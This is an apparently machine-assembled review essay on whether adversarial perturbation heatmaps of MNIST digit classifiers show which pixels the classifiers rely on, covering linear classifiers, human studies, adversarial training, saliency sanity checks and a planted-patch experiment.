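In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) to tell 3s from 7s. An SVM looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. Theirs misclassified 2.7% of unaltered images, but 99% of the test images after a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6, about half the length of an average digit. Drawn as a picture, its weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7.

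A very simple classifier has exactly these weights. The nearest-centroid classifier compares an image x with the average 3, m₃, and the average 7, m₇, and picks the closer one. It answers "3" if

|x − m₃|² < |x − m₇|², which simplifies to 2(m₃ − m₇) · x > |m₃|² − |m₇|²

Each pixel's weight is therefore proportional to the difference in its average ink between the two digits. If a pixel has an average value of 0.6 in 3s and 0.1 in 7s, an attacker who wants a 3 read as a 7 should lower that pixel's value.

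Tanay and Griffin judged the resemblance by eye. Goodfellow and colleagues had published a picture of the weights of a similar linear classifier for the same two digits and thought that a person would not readily connect the pattern with 3s and 7s, but Tanay and Griffin looked at that picture and disagreed.

The resemblance also depends on how strongly training penalises large weights. According to Tanay and Griffin, a strong penalty brings the SVM close to the nearest-centroid classifier, while a weak one lets the boundary tilt along directions in which the training images hardly vary. For example, if a pixel near the border has ink in only a few training images, a large weight there can correct the classifier's answers on those images and barely affect the rest, but an attacker can change that pixel in any image. The heatmap would have a bright spot where digits almost never have ink. A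 weaker penalty can also reduce the error below 2.7%, so the classifier with the most readable map is not necessarily the most accurate.

A linear classifier for ten digits has one map of weights per digit. Khabarlak and Koriashkina recognised most of their classifier's ten maps as rough digit shapes. As noted earlier, brightening pixels to turn a 4 into a 9 helps most below the gap at the top of the 4, rather than in the gap itself. The pixels that count most against a 9 are outside the digit's outline, in the top corners and at the middle left, which the researchers take as a hint that 9s have rounded edges.

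They also altered the test images to try to make the classifier read them as each of the other digits, and measured how similar each altered image was to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. Turning a 0 into a 1 preserved the image better than turning a 1 into a 0, by 0.21. They attribute this to the blank centre a 0 needs, which is where a 1 has its stroke. JSMA showed the opposite pattern, with 1 an easy starting digit and 0 an easy target. The published JSMA matrices come from attacks that could only add ink, while Khabarlak and Koriashkina's attack can remove it. The contrast supports the idea that JSMA's pattern came largely from that restriction, but only tentatively, because the classifiers and the measures also differ.

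### Erasing and redrawing strokes

Deeper networks have no single set of weights to draw, so their perturbations differ from image to image. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce a randomly chosen wrong digit. They attacked 125 correctly classified MNIST images on each of two classifiers, a linear one with about 7.5% error and a convolutional network with 0.8% error. The perturbations they displayed had no obvious form apart from a faint "erasing-and-rewriting" effect.

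Excess kurtosis measures how unevenly the changes were spread across the pixels. It is zero for a normal distribution and rises when a few values are much more extreme than the rest. It averaged 7.8 for the linear classifier and 17.6 for the convolutional network. A perturbation that raised some pixels, lowered equally many by the same amount and left the rest alone would have an excess kurtosis of 7.8 if it changed about 9% of the pixels, and 17.6 if it changed about 5%. The network's perturbations were therefore more concentrated, although the values varied considerably between images.

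*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* shows one image of each digit, attacked on a small network with an L2 perturbation of length 1. The perturbations were hard to interpret on their own, even when made ten times larger, but adding the enlarged versions to the images revealed changes in shape. The 3 gained strokes that made it look more like an 8, and the 6 lost one part and gained another, so that it resembled a 5. The 0, 1 and 9 remained clear, while the 4, 5, 7 and 8 became fuzzy.

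The formula for the gradient suggests why an attack might erase one digit and draw another. For the cross-entropy loss,

∇ₓL = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇ₓzₖ

where pₖ is the probability of digit k, zₖ is its logit, and yₖ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. Suppose that the network gives an image of a 3 a probability of 0.6 of being a 3 and 0.39 of being an 8. The gradient is then approximately −0.4 × ∇ₓz₃ + 0.39 × ∇ₓz₈. A step in this direction removes what makes the image a 3 and adds what makes it an 8. If the remaining probability were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, each would contribute only 0.044, and the result would be a blur of nine digits.

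This fits the 3 and the fuzzy digits well. The paper also argues that the 0, 1 and 9 stayed clear because the network was confident about them, which makes every pₖ − yₖ small. This argument is unconvincing because the attack rescales each perturbation to the same length, which cancels the effect of a small gradient. With only one image per digit, chance could also explain which digits changed shape.

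### Averaging over noisy copies and networks

Menn and Lee's averaging method produces clearer pictures from the same kinds of attack. They trained 100 networks of the same design from different random weights. For each of 100 test images, ten of each digit, they made 20 noisy copies and averaged the 2,000 perturbations, one for each copy on each network. As described earlier, they then reversed the signs and checked how often a separate network recognised the original digit.

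To test whether the perturbations still worked as attacks, they kept only the sign of each pixel's change, set its size to 0.2, and added the result to the original image. Random signs of the same size left the separate network's accuracy at 88%.

| Attack | Recognised, one network | Recognised, averaged | Accuracy under attack, one network | Accuracy under attack, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
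| BIM | 18% | 57% | 3% | 0% |
| DeepFool | 17% | 68% | 15% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 46% | 44% | 56% | 3% |

With 100 images, these percentages have a margin of error of up to ten points. The gains for BIM and DeepFool are far too large to be due to chance, but the two-point difference for the Carlini-Wagner attack could easily be. Menn and Lee did not clip the individual perturbations before averaging, so the negative of the digit in their heatmaps is not the artefact that clipping can produce.

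The scoring may exaggerate the improvement, however. It turned even negligible positive values into full ink, so faint background noise could keep the scoring network from recognising a digit. Averaging removes much of that noise. The Carlini-Wagner attack left little noise, which may be why its perturbations were fairly recognisable without averaging. The scoring network also has to pick one of the ten digits, even for a meaningless picture. When Menn and Lee gave their MNIST networks pure noise, the networks classified most of it as "8".

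They conclude that human-recognisable information is what fools the networks. The Carlini-Wagner results fit this conclusion poorly, because averaging made the attack much stronger without making the pictures more recognisable. Keeping only the signs of the changes complicates the comparison, since it gives the smallest changes as much weight as the largest.

Menn and Lee could see both new and erased strokes by eye. The perturbations of a 1 contained a fuzzy 4 under BIM and a clear 7 under the Carlini-Wagner attack. In targeted attacks, averaging made more of the altered digits look like their targets. Menn and Lee had chosen targets that required changing only part of the digit, such as 4 to 9 and 3 to 5, so less similar pairs might give less convincing pictures. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) also reports both erasing and drawing,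 and shows frog-shaped features that emerge when perturbations from several networks are averaged.

In another test, Menn and Lee started from random noise and perturbed it to make networks classify it as a chosen digit. The perturbation from one network was hard to recognise, but the average over 100 networks showed a readable digit. Averaging therefore shows what many networks have in common, and may hide the peculiarities of the one network a researcher wants to understand.

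### Whether people can guess the wrong label

Asking people is a better test of whether they can recognise perturbations. Papernot and colleagues had asked participants which digit an altered image showed, and most still named the original. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, instead asked participants to guess the machine's wrong answer.

Zhou and Firestone used 100 digits that JSMA had altered to fool a LeNet network. Participants saw one altered digit at a time, along with ten ordinary digits, and picked the digit they thought the network had mistaken it for. They could not pick the original digit, so they had a one in nine chance of guessing correctly. Of the 200 people recruited, 164 remained after the researchers excluded those who did not finish or who clicked too quickly. Agreement with the network was above chance for 89% of participants and for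 73% of images.

These percentages are easy to misread because they give a participant who barely beats chance the same weight as one who agrees with the machine every time, as Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* Even if all 164 people had guessed at random, agreement would have been above chance for a little under half of the images. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants agreed with the machine on only 16% of digits on average, compared with 11% for random guessing.

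People can see something of the target digit in these images, but usually not enough to identify it. JSMA also makes the digit easier to recognise because it turns pixels fully white. Zhou and Firestone acknowledge that the attack changed as many as 14% of the pixels, often in important parts of the original digit, and they doubt that people could decipher attacks that make tiny changes to every pixel.

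Dujmović and colleagues also tested images that an evolutionary algorithm had generated so that a network would classify them as digits, although they contained none. They showed 198 people ten noise-like images and ten with regular patterns. People agreed with the network's classifications at chance level for the noise-like images and slightly above chance for the patterned ones. A network can therefore assign high confidence to a digit that people don't see in the image.

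### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training is said to make perturbations look more like pen strokes. The best evidence on MNIST comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They first trained two linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s, one on ordinary images and one on images attacked with an L∞ budget of 0.2:

| Training | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Accuracy under attack, test images | Sum of absolute weights |
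|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.38% | 92.10% | 14.95% | 41.08 |
| Adversarial | 94.05% | 70.05% | 74.65% | 13.69 |

One of the figures in the second row must be wrong, because accuracy under a worst-case attack cannot exceed clean accuracy. The 70.05% is probably a misprint, since the same classifier got 94.05% of the training images right.

Tsipras and colleagues measured the difference between the maps by plotting each pixel's weight against its correlation with the label. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation, while the adversarially trained one used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a certain threshold.

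The threshold follows from what an attacker can do to a linear classifier. Let the label y be +1 for a 7 and −1 for a 5, and let cᵢ be the average of y times the value of pixel i. A weight wᵢ with the right sign adds |wᵢ| × |cᵢ| to the average score in favour of the correct digit, and the attacker can take away ε × |wᵢ|. The net gain is

|wᵢ| × (|cᵢ| − ε)

so a pixel is worth using only if |cᵢ| is greater than ε. With equal numbers of 5s and 7s, cᵢ is half the difference between the average 7 and the average 5 at that pixel. At ε = 0.2, average ink must therefore differ by more than 0.4. A pixel with a difference of 0.5 gains 0.05 per unit of weight, and one with a difference of 0.3 loses 0.05. By this rough calculation, the robust classifier's map is confined to the strongest parts of the difference between the two average digits.

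Some of the ordinary classifier's weights may reflect accidents of the training sample. In any finite set of images, a pixel unrelated to the label will by chance have slightly more ink in one class, and ordinary training will use the difference. An L∞ attack then changes that pixel by the full budget, like any other. Tsipras and colleagues also used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. The resulting classifier withstood attacks even better than the adversarially trained one, so a robust map of this kind does not require adversarial training.

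The evidence for convolutional networks is visual. Tsipras and colleagues drew the gradient of the loss for a small number of digits, including ten chosen at random. The gradients of the ordinary network looked noisy, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed features such as edges. They also ran PGD with an L2 budget of 4, well above the 1.5 used in training. The altered images often looked like another digit for the adversarially trained networks, but looked like noisy versions of the original for the ordinary network. They describe their gradient experiments as only exploratory.

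Schott and colleagues viewed the 2017 PGD-trained network differently, saying its perturbations "make little sense to humans". Their own ABS model did better, because most of its adversarial examples moved towards the point where a person would also hesitate between the two digits. The disagreement may come partly from the attacks, since Schott and colleagues looked for the smallest successful perturbations in several norms, while Tsipras and colleagues displayed gradients and large changes. Neither group measured how recognisable the perturbations were to people.

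The clean gradients of networks trained on L∞ attacks may also have a simpler cause. As described earlier, these networks learn filters that ignore pixel values below a threshold. If every filter in the first layer does this, the gradient at a blank pixel is zero, and only inked pixels can appear on the map. The gradient would then take the shape of the digit regardless of what the later layers learned. Networks trained only on L2 attacks would be a better test, if they do not learn the same filters.

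Attempts to replace visual judgement with a number have run into a related problem. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* measures how well an image x matches its map m, a property called alignment. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) warns that blank regions distort the measure on MNIST. In essence, alignment is

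x · m / |m|

For an image with one inked pixel and one blank pixel, (1, 0), a map that marks only the inked pixel, (1, 0), has an alignment of 1, while a map that marks both, (1, 1), has an alignment of 0.71. Marking a blank pixel lowers alignment even when the lack of ink there helps to identify the digit, as the gap at the top of a 4 helps to distinguish it from a 9. High alignment on digits may therefore show only that a map marks inked pixels.

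*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) did ask people to compare networks, but it tested gradient regularisation, which adds a penalty for large gradients to the loss, instead of adversarial training. Participants judged adversarial digits made for ordinary, distilled and gradient-regularised networks. They were most likely to see an image as its target digit if it was made for a gradient-regularised network. The results are also relevant to adversarial training because, according to *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, training on the worst small perturbation has approximately the same effect as gradient regularisation.

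*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) gives more detail on the same experiment and describes it as small. The researchers compared how often participants found the networks' errors unreasonable. On MNIST, the difference between ordinary and gradient-regularised networks had a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. But all the written comments on the JSMA images described a clear difference between the gradient-regularised network and the other two, and one participant said its perturbations felt "more intentional".

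## Do the highlighted pixels show what the classifier relies on?

A bright pixel on an attack heatmap marks sensitivity, meaning that the classifier's output changes when an attacker changes that pixel. The classifier relies on a pixel if its answers on unaltered digits depend on what the pixel shows. A pixel can have either property without the other, so a bright pixel is not necessarily one that the classifier uses to recognise digits.

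### The case for reading the map as reliance

An attack is an experiment on the classifier that changes certain pixels and leaves the rest alone. When the answer changes, those pixels must have a causal effect on it. For a linear classifier, this is nearly enough to show that the classifier relies on those pixels, because the weights that determine the L2 perturbation also produce the score of every clean digit.

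People also read gradient maps as showing which pixels a classifier relies on. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) applies this reading to a small network that tells 4s from 9s. On a correctly classified 4, the map was bright along the vertical stem and the crossbar. On a 4 that the network misread as a 9, it was bright on the upper stem and the empty space beside it, and the paper attributes the error to this shift. The explanation is plausible, and therefore easy to accept without a test, because 4s and 9s differ near the top.

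### A sensitive pixel that the classifier never uses

The objection is that an attacker looks for any place where the output can be moved, including places where ordinary digits never have ink. Suppose that a classifier tells 7s from 3s using two pixels. The stroke pixel is 1 in every 7 and 0 in every 3, and the corner pixel is 0 in every digit. The classifier answers "7" if this score is positive:

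score = 4 × min(stroke, 0.5) − 5 × corner − 1

Every 7 scores 1 and every 3 scores −1, so clean accuracy is 100%. Because of the "min", extra ink in the stroke pixel doesn't change the score once the pixel's value reaches 0.5.

| | Stroke pixel | Corner pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the score at a 7 | 0 | −5 |
| Change needed to bring a 7 to the boundary | −0.75 | +0.2 |
| Clean accuracy after shuffling the pixel's values among the images | about 50% | 100% |

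An attacker who wants a small perturbation raises the corner pixel, so the heatmap for a batch of 7s has one bright spot, in a place where no digit has ink. Yet the clean answers depend entirely on the stroke pixel, which is dark on the map. (Attacks on 3s would mark the stroke pixel, because the corner pixel can't go below 0.)

Something similar can happen in a real network. If a pixel is blank in every training image, a weight that multiplies it directly has no effect on the training loss. The weight therefore keeps its random starting value unless training penalises large weights, and an attacker can exploit it. In a convolutional network, the first-layer weights are trained, but the same filters also slide over the blank border and respond to any ink an attacker adds there.

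A classifier can also use blank pixels, though, since the gap at the top of a 4 helps to distinguish it from a 9. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) describes a broader case, in which networks classified digits surrounded by stray pieces of other digits. When the networks were trained with label smoothing, which softens the training labels, their maps concentrated on the digit itself for most digits, but for 1s they covered the whole image, including areas without any strokes. The paper's explanation is that a straight line could belong to the clutter, so the network checks the whole image for curves. It is therefore more useful to consider whether a pixel varies among ordinary digits than whether it is blank, because a pixel that never varies can't help to tell them apart.

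### A region known to be irrelevant

Researchers seldom know which pixels a network relies on, so it helps to build images where they do know. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image is a stack of two 28 by 28 blocks. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other contained a square pattern of lines that was the same in every image. The digit was on top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

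Ordinary networks reached 99.99% test accuracy, and blacking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Their gradients still highlighted both the digit and the pattern. The gradients of networks adversarially trained in the L2 norm highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this fault feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places that matter in other images. When they put the digit on top in every image, the ordinary networks' gradients marked only the digit. They also proved a version of the result for a simplified task, in which the label appears in one of several possible positions and the other positions contain only noise. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is an optimal solution whose gradient is equally large at every position where the label could appear and zero everywhere else.

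Leakage distorts a map of a whole batch less than a map of one image. A map averaged over BlockMNIST would highlight both halves, which is correct for the batch because the digit appears in each half equally often. MNIST digits are also centred, so their position is fixed, as in the version of BlockMNIST with the digit always on top. Their strokes still vary in position, so the gradient for one 4 may highlight pixels where other 4s have their crossbar.

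### Gradients, occlusion and class activation maps

Other methods for making heatmaps do not require an attack, but they have blind spots of their own. On digits, an important difference is whether a method can mark a blank pixel at all:

| Map | Value it shows | Can it mark a blank pixel? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack map | The change that the attack made | Yes |
| Plain gradient | How a class score responds to a slight change in the pixel | Yes |
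| Gradient times input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | No |
| Occlusion | The drop in the score when the researcher covers a small patch | Only if the cover is not black |
| Grad-CAM | The weighted activity of a convolutional layer | Yes, as part of a larger area |

A plain gradient keeps the differences in size that an L∞ attack discards, but it measures only the effect of slight changes, so it misses the stroke pixel in the example above. Occlusion makes a large change and would find that pixel, but it can miss pixels that matter only in combination because it covers one patch at a time.

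Grad-CAM, a class activation mapping method, computes the gradient of a class score with respect to the output of each filter in a chosen convolutional layer, usually the last. It averages each filter's gradient over all positions to get one weight per filter, then adds up the filters' outputs using these weights and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map has the same resolution as the chosen layer. If a digit network halves the width and height of a 28 by 28 image before its last convolutional layer, the map has at most 14 by 14 cells. This is fine enough to tell the top of a digit from the bottom, but too coarse to check a claim about single pixels.

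The relevant pixels also depend on which digits the network has to tell apart. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) used its own method to rank the input pixels of a fully connected digit network. When the network had to tell 0s from 8s, the most important pixels were in the inner bar of the 8. For 1s and 7s, they were in the top bar of the 7 and the places that reflect its width and angle. The ranking changed substantially once the network had to recognise all ten digits, because other digits have a top bar too. An attack map for turning 7s into 1s can therefore differ from a map of how the network recognises 7s in general, even if both are accurate.

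### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, look for pixels that are enough on their own for the classifier to give the same answer. A sufficient input subset is a small set of pixels that keeps the probability of the predicted digit at 0.7 or more when every other pixel takes its average value over the dataset. The search for one image works as follows:

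1. Find the pixel whose replacement by its average lowers the probability least, and replace it. Repeat until no original pixels are left, and record the order.
2. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one replaced, until the probability reaches 0.7. The restored pixels are the first subset.
3. Replace that subset in the original image and search the remaining pixels for another one. Stop when the remaining pixels can no longer reach 0.7.

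For the first subset alone, the first step takes 784 + 783 + … + 1 = 307,720 classifications, though a computer can run many of them at once. The step continues after the probability first drops below 0.7, because the probability can rise again. In one image of a 9, stopping at the first drop would have given an unnecessarily large subset. The method guarantees that no single pixel in a subset is unnecessary, but a smaller subset might still exist.

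Carter and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional network with 99.1% test accuracy. They used the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack to change a 9 so that the network confidently classified it as a 4. It wasn't obvious from looking at the altered image what the attack had done, but the image's sufficient subsets were very different from those of the original 9 and resembled the patterns the network typically uses to recognise real 4s.

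For this image, the attack seems to have worked by adding features that the network relies on, which supports using the perturbation to identify such features. But this is only one example, and a favourable one, because 4s and 9s share most of their strokes. A sufficient subset for the "4" can also include strokes of the original 9 that the attack left alone, which a perturbation map omits because it shows only the pixels that changed.

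Sufficient subsets have limits too. An image can have several that do not overlap, so a pixel can belong to one and still be dispensable. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) similarly argues that if several minimal sets of inputs can each justify the answer, a heatmap's single ranking of the pixels may match one set and not the others. A few pixels on an averaged background are also unlike anything in the training data. Searching for a small set that keeps the network confident is an optimisation against the network, so it could in principle find the same kind of odd patterns as an attack.

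Two networks can also rely on different evidence for the same answer. Carter and colleagues compared the convolutional network with a fully connected one of similar accuracy. For 4s, the convolutional network mostly needed short, connected pieces of stroke, while the fully connected network needed pixels spread over the whole digit. A subset of pixels sufficient for one network was usually not sufficient for the other.

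### Attacking only the marked pixels

A simple first test is to let the attacker change only the brightest pixels on the map, for example the top 50, and compare the success rate with the rates for other sets of the same size. The researcher should choose the pixels using one half of the images and run the test on the other half. Otherwise the result will partly reflect pixels that happened to work on the images used to make the map.

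Random pixels are a weak comparison because about half of them would fall in the nearly blank outer frame, so almost any map of the digits would do better. The 50 pixels with the highest average ink are a stricter comparison. Suppose the attack succeeds on 60% of images using the marked pixels, 10% using random pixels and 57% using high-ink pixels. The map would then reveal little about the classifier beyond what an average image of the digits already shows.

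*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) describes an existing measure that counts a set of pixels as influential if a small perturbation confined to that set can change the classifier's answer. The paper also warns that the classifier's robustness can bias tests of how stable an explanation is under attack. The same problem applies here, because restricted attacks will succeed less often on a robust network, however good its map is. The comparison should therefore be between sets of pixels on the same network.

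However large the difference, this test measures sensitivity only. In the two-pixel example, the corner pixel would pass it easily.

### Removing the marked pixels from clean digits

A researcher can test reliance by replacing the highlighted pixels in unaltered images and measuring how far accuracy falls, but the result depends on the replacement value. In the two-pixel example, setting the stroke pixel to 0 makes the classifier label every 7 as a 3 and doesn't change its labels for the 3s. Setting the pixel to its average of 0.5 instead makes it label every 3 as a 7, with no change for the 7s. Either test alone would suggest that the classifier relies on the pixel for only one of the two digits.

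Black is a particularly bad replacement on MNIST because blank pixels are already black, so it can never reveal reliance on a gap. Carter and colleagues also found that zeros affected predictions more than averages did, and they report that averages gave roughly the same results as values sampled from other images. For a single pixel, sampling seems to match the definition of reliance best. It leaves a pixel blank if that pixel is always blank, but it sometimes puts ink from another digit in the gap of a 4.

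*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two ways to score the result. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the top features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top features remain. The two scores can disagree, for example when either of two strokes is enough to identify a digit. Removing one stroke then causes no drop, which suggests that it is unimportant, but keeping only that stroke also causes no drop, which suggests that it is all the network needs.

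A common score compares how quickly performance falls when the most important parts of an image are removed first and when the least important are removed first. With a good ranking, it falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) applies this test to photographs divided into 196 patches, blacking them out one at a time. On ImageNet, the areas under the two performance curves were 0.165 and 0.548 for the paper's own method, a difference of 0.382. For an older method, attention rollout, the difference was 0.269.

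*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) tests whether a mammogram classifier uses a lesion by filling the lesion in from the surrounding tissue and measuring the drop in the classifier's score. It then subtracts the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. This control would suit MNIST digits well, with the outline of the marked region moved to other parts of the central square. It would show whether the location matters or whether any hole of that shape disrupts the classification.

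But a removal test can itself act as an attack. Blacking out pixels in the order of their gradients is close to an L0 attack that only darkens, so a large drop may again reflect sensitivity to strange images. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by defining an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated kind of intervention and the model was trained on inputs altered in that way. A digit network trained on images with missing pixels would meet the second condition.

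Another remedy is to retrain. Shah and colleagues kept only the top k% of pixels in each image by gradient size, trained a new network on the resulting images, and measured its accuracy. They did the same with the bottom k% and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. A positive difference means that the pixels with large gradients contain more information about the label than those with small gradients.

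| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SVHN | Positive | Positive, and clearly larger |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | For most k, no better than a random ranking | Positive |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 and ten groups of ImageNet classes | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

On the photographs, the pixels with the largest gradients in ordinary networks were thus less informative than those with the smallest. The Fashion-MNIST result is more relevant to digits because the images have the same format. These are gradient maps rather than attack maps, but FGSM and PGD get their directions from the same kind of gradients. Shah and colleagues report that the results also hold for gradients of the loss. Retraining shows whether the pixels contain useful information, but not whether the original network used it, because a new network may learn to use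 information that the original one ignored.

### Randomising the network

If a map reflects what a network learned from its training data, it should change when the weights or the training labels are randomised. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than guessing on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

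Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it computes the gradient, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized.

In maps from methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values, the signs changed quickly but the outline of the object remained visible. The effect was especially strong on MNIST, where the background pixels are zero and so is their product with the gradient. A 0 was still recognisable in maps from a network trained on random labels, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a genuine explanation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) adds that for some methods, numerical measures could distinguish the two kinds of network even though their maps looked very similar.

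The test's result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did plain gradients. A method may therefore fail on ordinary digits partly because each image has only one object to mark.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test attack maps, but their method also applies to them. A network with random weights gets only about 10% of digits right, so the attack should start from the network's own answer, right or wrong, and the researcher should compare the maps rather than the success rates. A signed FGSM map could easily fail this test, because clipping alone can produce a negative of the average digit, whatever the weights. Passing would rule out such artefacts but would not show that the classifier relies on the highlighted pixels,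 since the gradient in the two-pixel example depends entirely on the weights and still marks the wrong pixel.

### What each result would mean

The remaining check is to repeat the mapping with different attacks, norms and random starts on the same network, and then on networks trained from different random weights. If two attacks on one network highlight different regions, at least part of the pattern comes from the attack. Maps from different networks may differ and still both be correct, because networks of similar accuracy can use different evidence.

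| Test | Result that supports the map | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only the marked pixels | Success is well above that for high-ink pixels, so the map locates sensitive pixels | Success is about the same, so the map adds little to the average digit |
| Replace the marked pixels in clean digits | Accuracy falls more than for control regions, so the network relies on them | Accuracy barely falls, so the pixels are unused or other pixels make up for them |
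| Randomise the weights | The map changes, so it depends on training | The map stays the same, so it comes from the images, the attack or the network's design |
| Change the attack or norm | The same regions stay bright | The pattern depends on the attack |
| Retrain from other random weights | The same regions stay bright, so the pattern is common to such networks | The pattern applies to one network only |

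If the objection is right, a map should pass the first test and fail the second, because the attack has found pixels that can change the output but that the classifier does not need to recognize ordinary digits. The same result could also occur if the information in those pixels is duplicated elsewhere. To rule this out, the researcher can remove larger groups of pixels together. No one appears to have published the full set of tests for perturbation heatmaps of MNIST.

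### A patch planted in the corner

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, gave networks a region to rely on and checked whether two kinds of map could find it. They altered the MNIST training set in two ways and trained a convolutional network on each version:

- They put a 3 by 3 patch in the shape of an x in the top left corner of half of the 0s, and relabelled those images as 1s.
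- They put a c-shaped patch in the top right corner of half of the 8s, and relabelled those images as 9s.

All other images were left unchanged. Both networks classified ordinary test digits almost perfectly. When every 0 in the test set had the patch, the first network classified them as 1s, and the second network failed on patched 8s in the same way. Since the patch is the only consistent difference between 0s labeled "0" and 0s labeled "1", the networks must have relied on it.

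Borji and Lin made their main maps from random noise rather than from attacks. They gave the network noise images, one million in their standard MNIST analysis, and averaged the images that it assigned to each digit. If ink in a certain place makes the network more likely to output "1", the noise images that it classifies as "1" will have slightly more ink there on average. For both patched networks, these averages had a strong spot where the patch had been, and otherwise looked much like the averages from a normal network. A similar experiment on CIFAR-10, in which half of the bird images had an H-shaped patch and the label "cat", also revealed the patch.

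They then averaged the gradient of the loss over the training images, which is closer to an attack map. This average also showed the patch, but only faintly, possibly because the network responds to the whole shape, so slightly changing one blank corner pixel has little effect. If so, an average gradient can understate a region the network relies on heavily.

The experiment is good evidence that a map can recover a known region, though under favourable conditions. The patch was in an otherwise blank corner, where even a faint spot stands out, and Borji and Lin judged the maps by eye. A patch that overlapped the strokes would be a harder test. Borji and Lin also did not make perturbation heatmaps of the patched networks. An attack that turns 8s into 9s ought to alter the corner, but with an L∞ budget of 0.3 it could add only a faint version of the patch and might change the strokes instead.

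Their results on normal networks give another reason not to judge maps by appearance. They used the ten noise averages as a crude classifier, assigning each test digit to the average it matched best. The averages from the convolutional network mostly looked like digits but classified only 25.8% of test digits correctly. Those from a simple linear classifier reached 47.6%, even though they did not look like digits. Using the average training image of each digit instead, which requires no trained network, gave 63.1%.

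The averages also worked poorly as perturbations. When Borji and Lin mixed 80% of each test digit with 20% of a noise average, the network classified the result as the target digit 21% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Mixing in 20% of the average target digit instead worked almost every time, but the change was plainly visible.

### Why a single bright pixel means little

Even a map that marks the right region may not identify the right pixel, because a successful one-pixel change often works at an adjacent pixel too. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* measured how often, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. For each successful one-pixel attack, the researchers made the same colour change once at a randomly chosen adjacent pixel and once at a random position in the image:

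| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Successful one-pixel attacks | 2,934 | 1,638 |
| Same change at an adjacent pixel | 33.1% succeed | 31.3% succeed |
| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% succeed | 3.1% succeed |

On LeNet, attacking an adjacent pixel was about seven times as likely to succeed as attacking a random one, and on ResNet it was ten times as likely. At these rates, two to three of a vulnerable pixel's eight neighbours would also be vulnerable on average. The attack reports only one vulnerable pixel, and a different random start might have found another.

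The two networks differ greatly in depth and in how often the original attack succeeded, yet their rates for adjacent pixels are nearly equal. The paper takes this as further evidence that overlapping convolutional filters are the cause. This is plausible, but neighbouring pixels in photographs also tend to have similar colours, which might contribute. Repeating the study on a fully connected network, which has no sliding filters, would help separate the two explanations.

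The exact position still matters, since about two thirds of the changes to adjacent pixels failed. The rates could differ for digits, where an ink pixel can be right next to blank paper. But for a convolutional network, it seems unwise to draw conclusions from one bright pixel with dark neighbours. Averaging the map over 3 by 3 squares before interpreting it would lose little reliable detail, and the attack and removal tests should use whole regions for the same reason.
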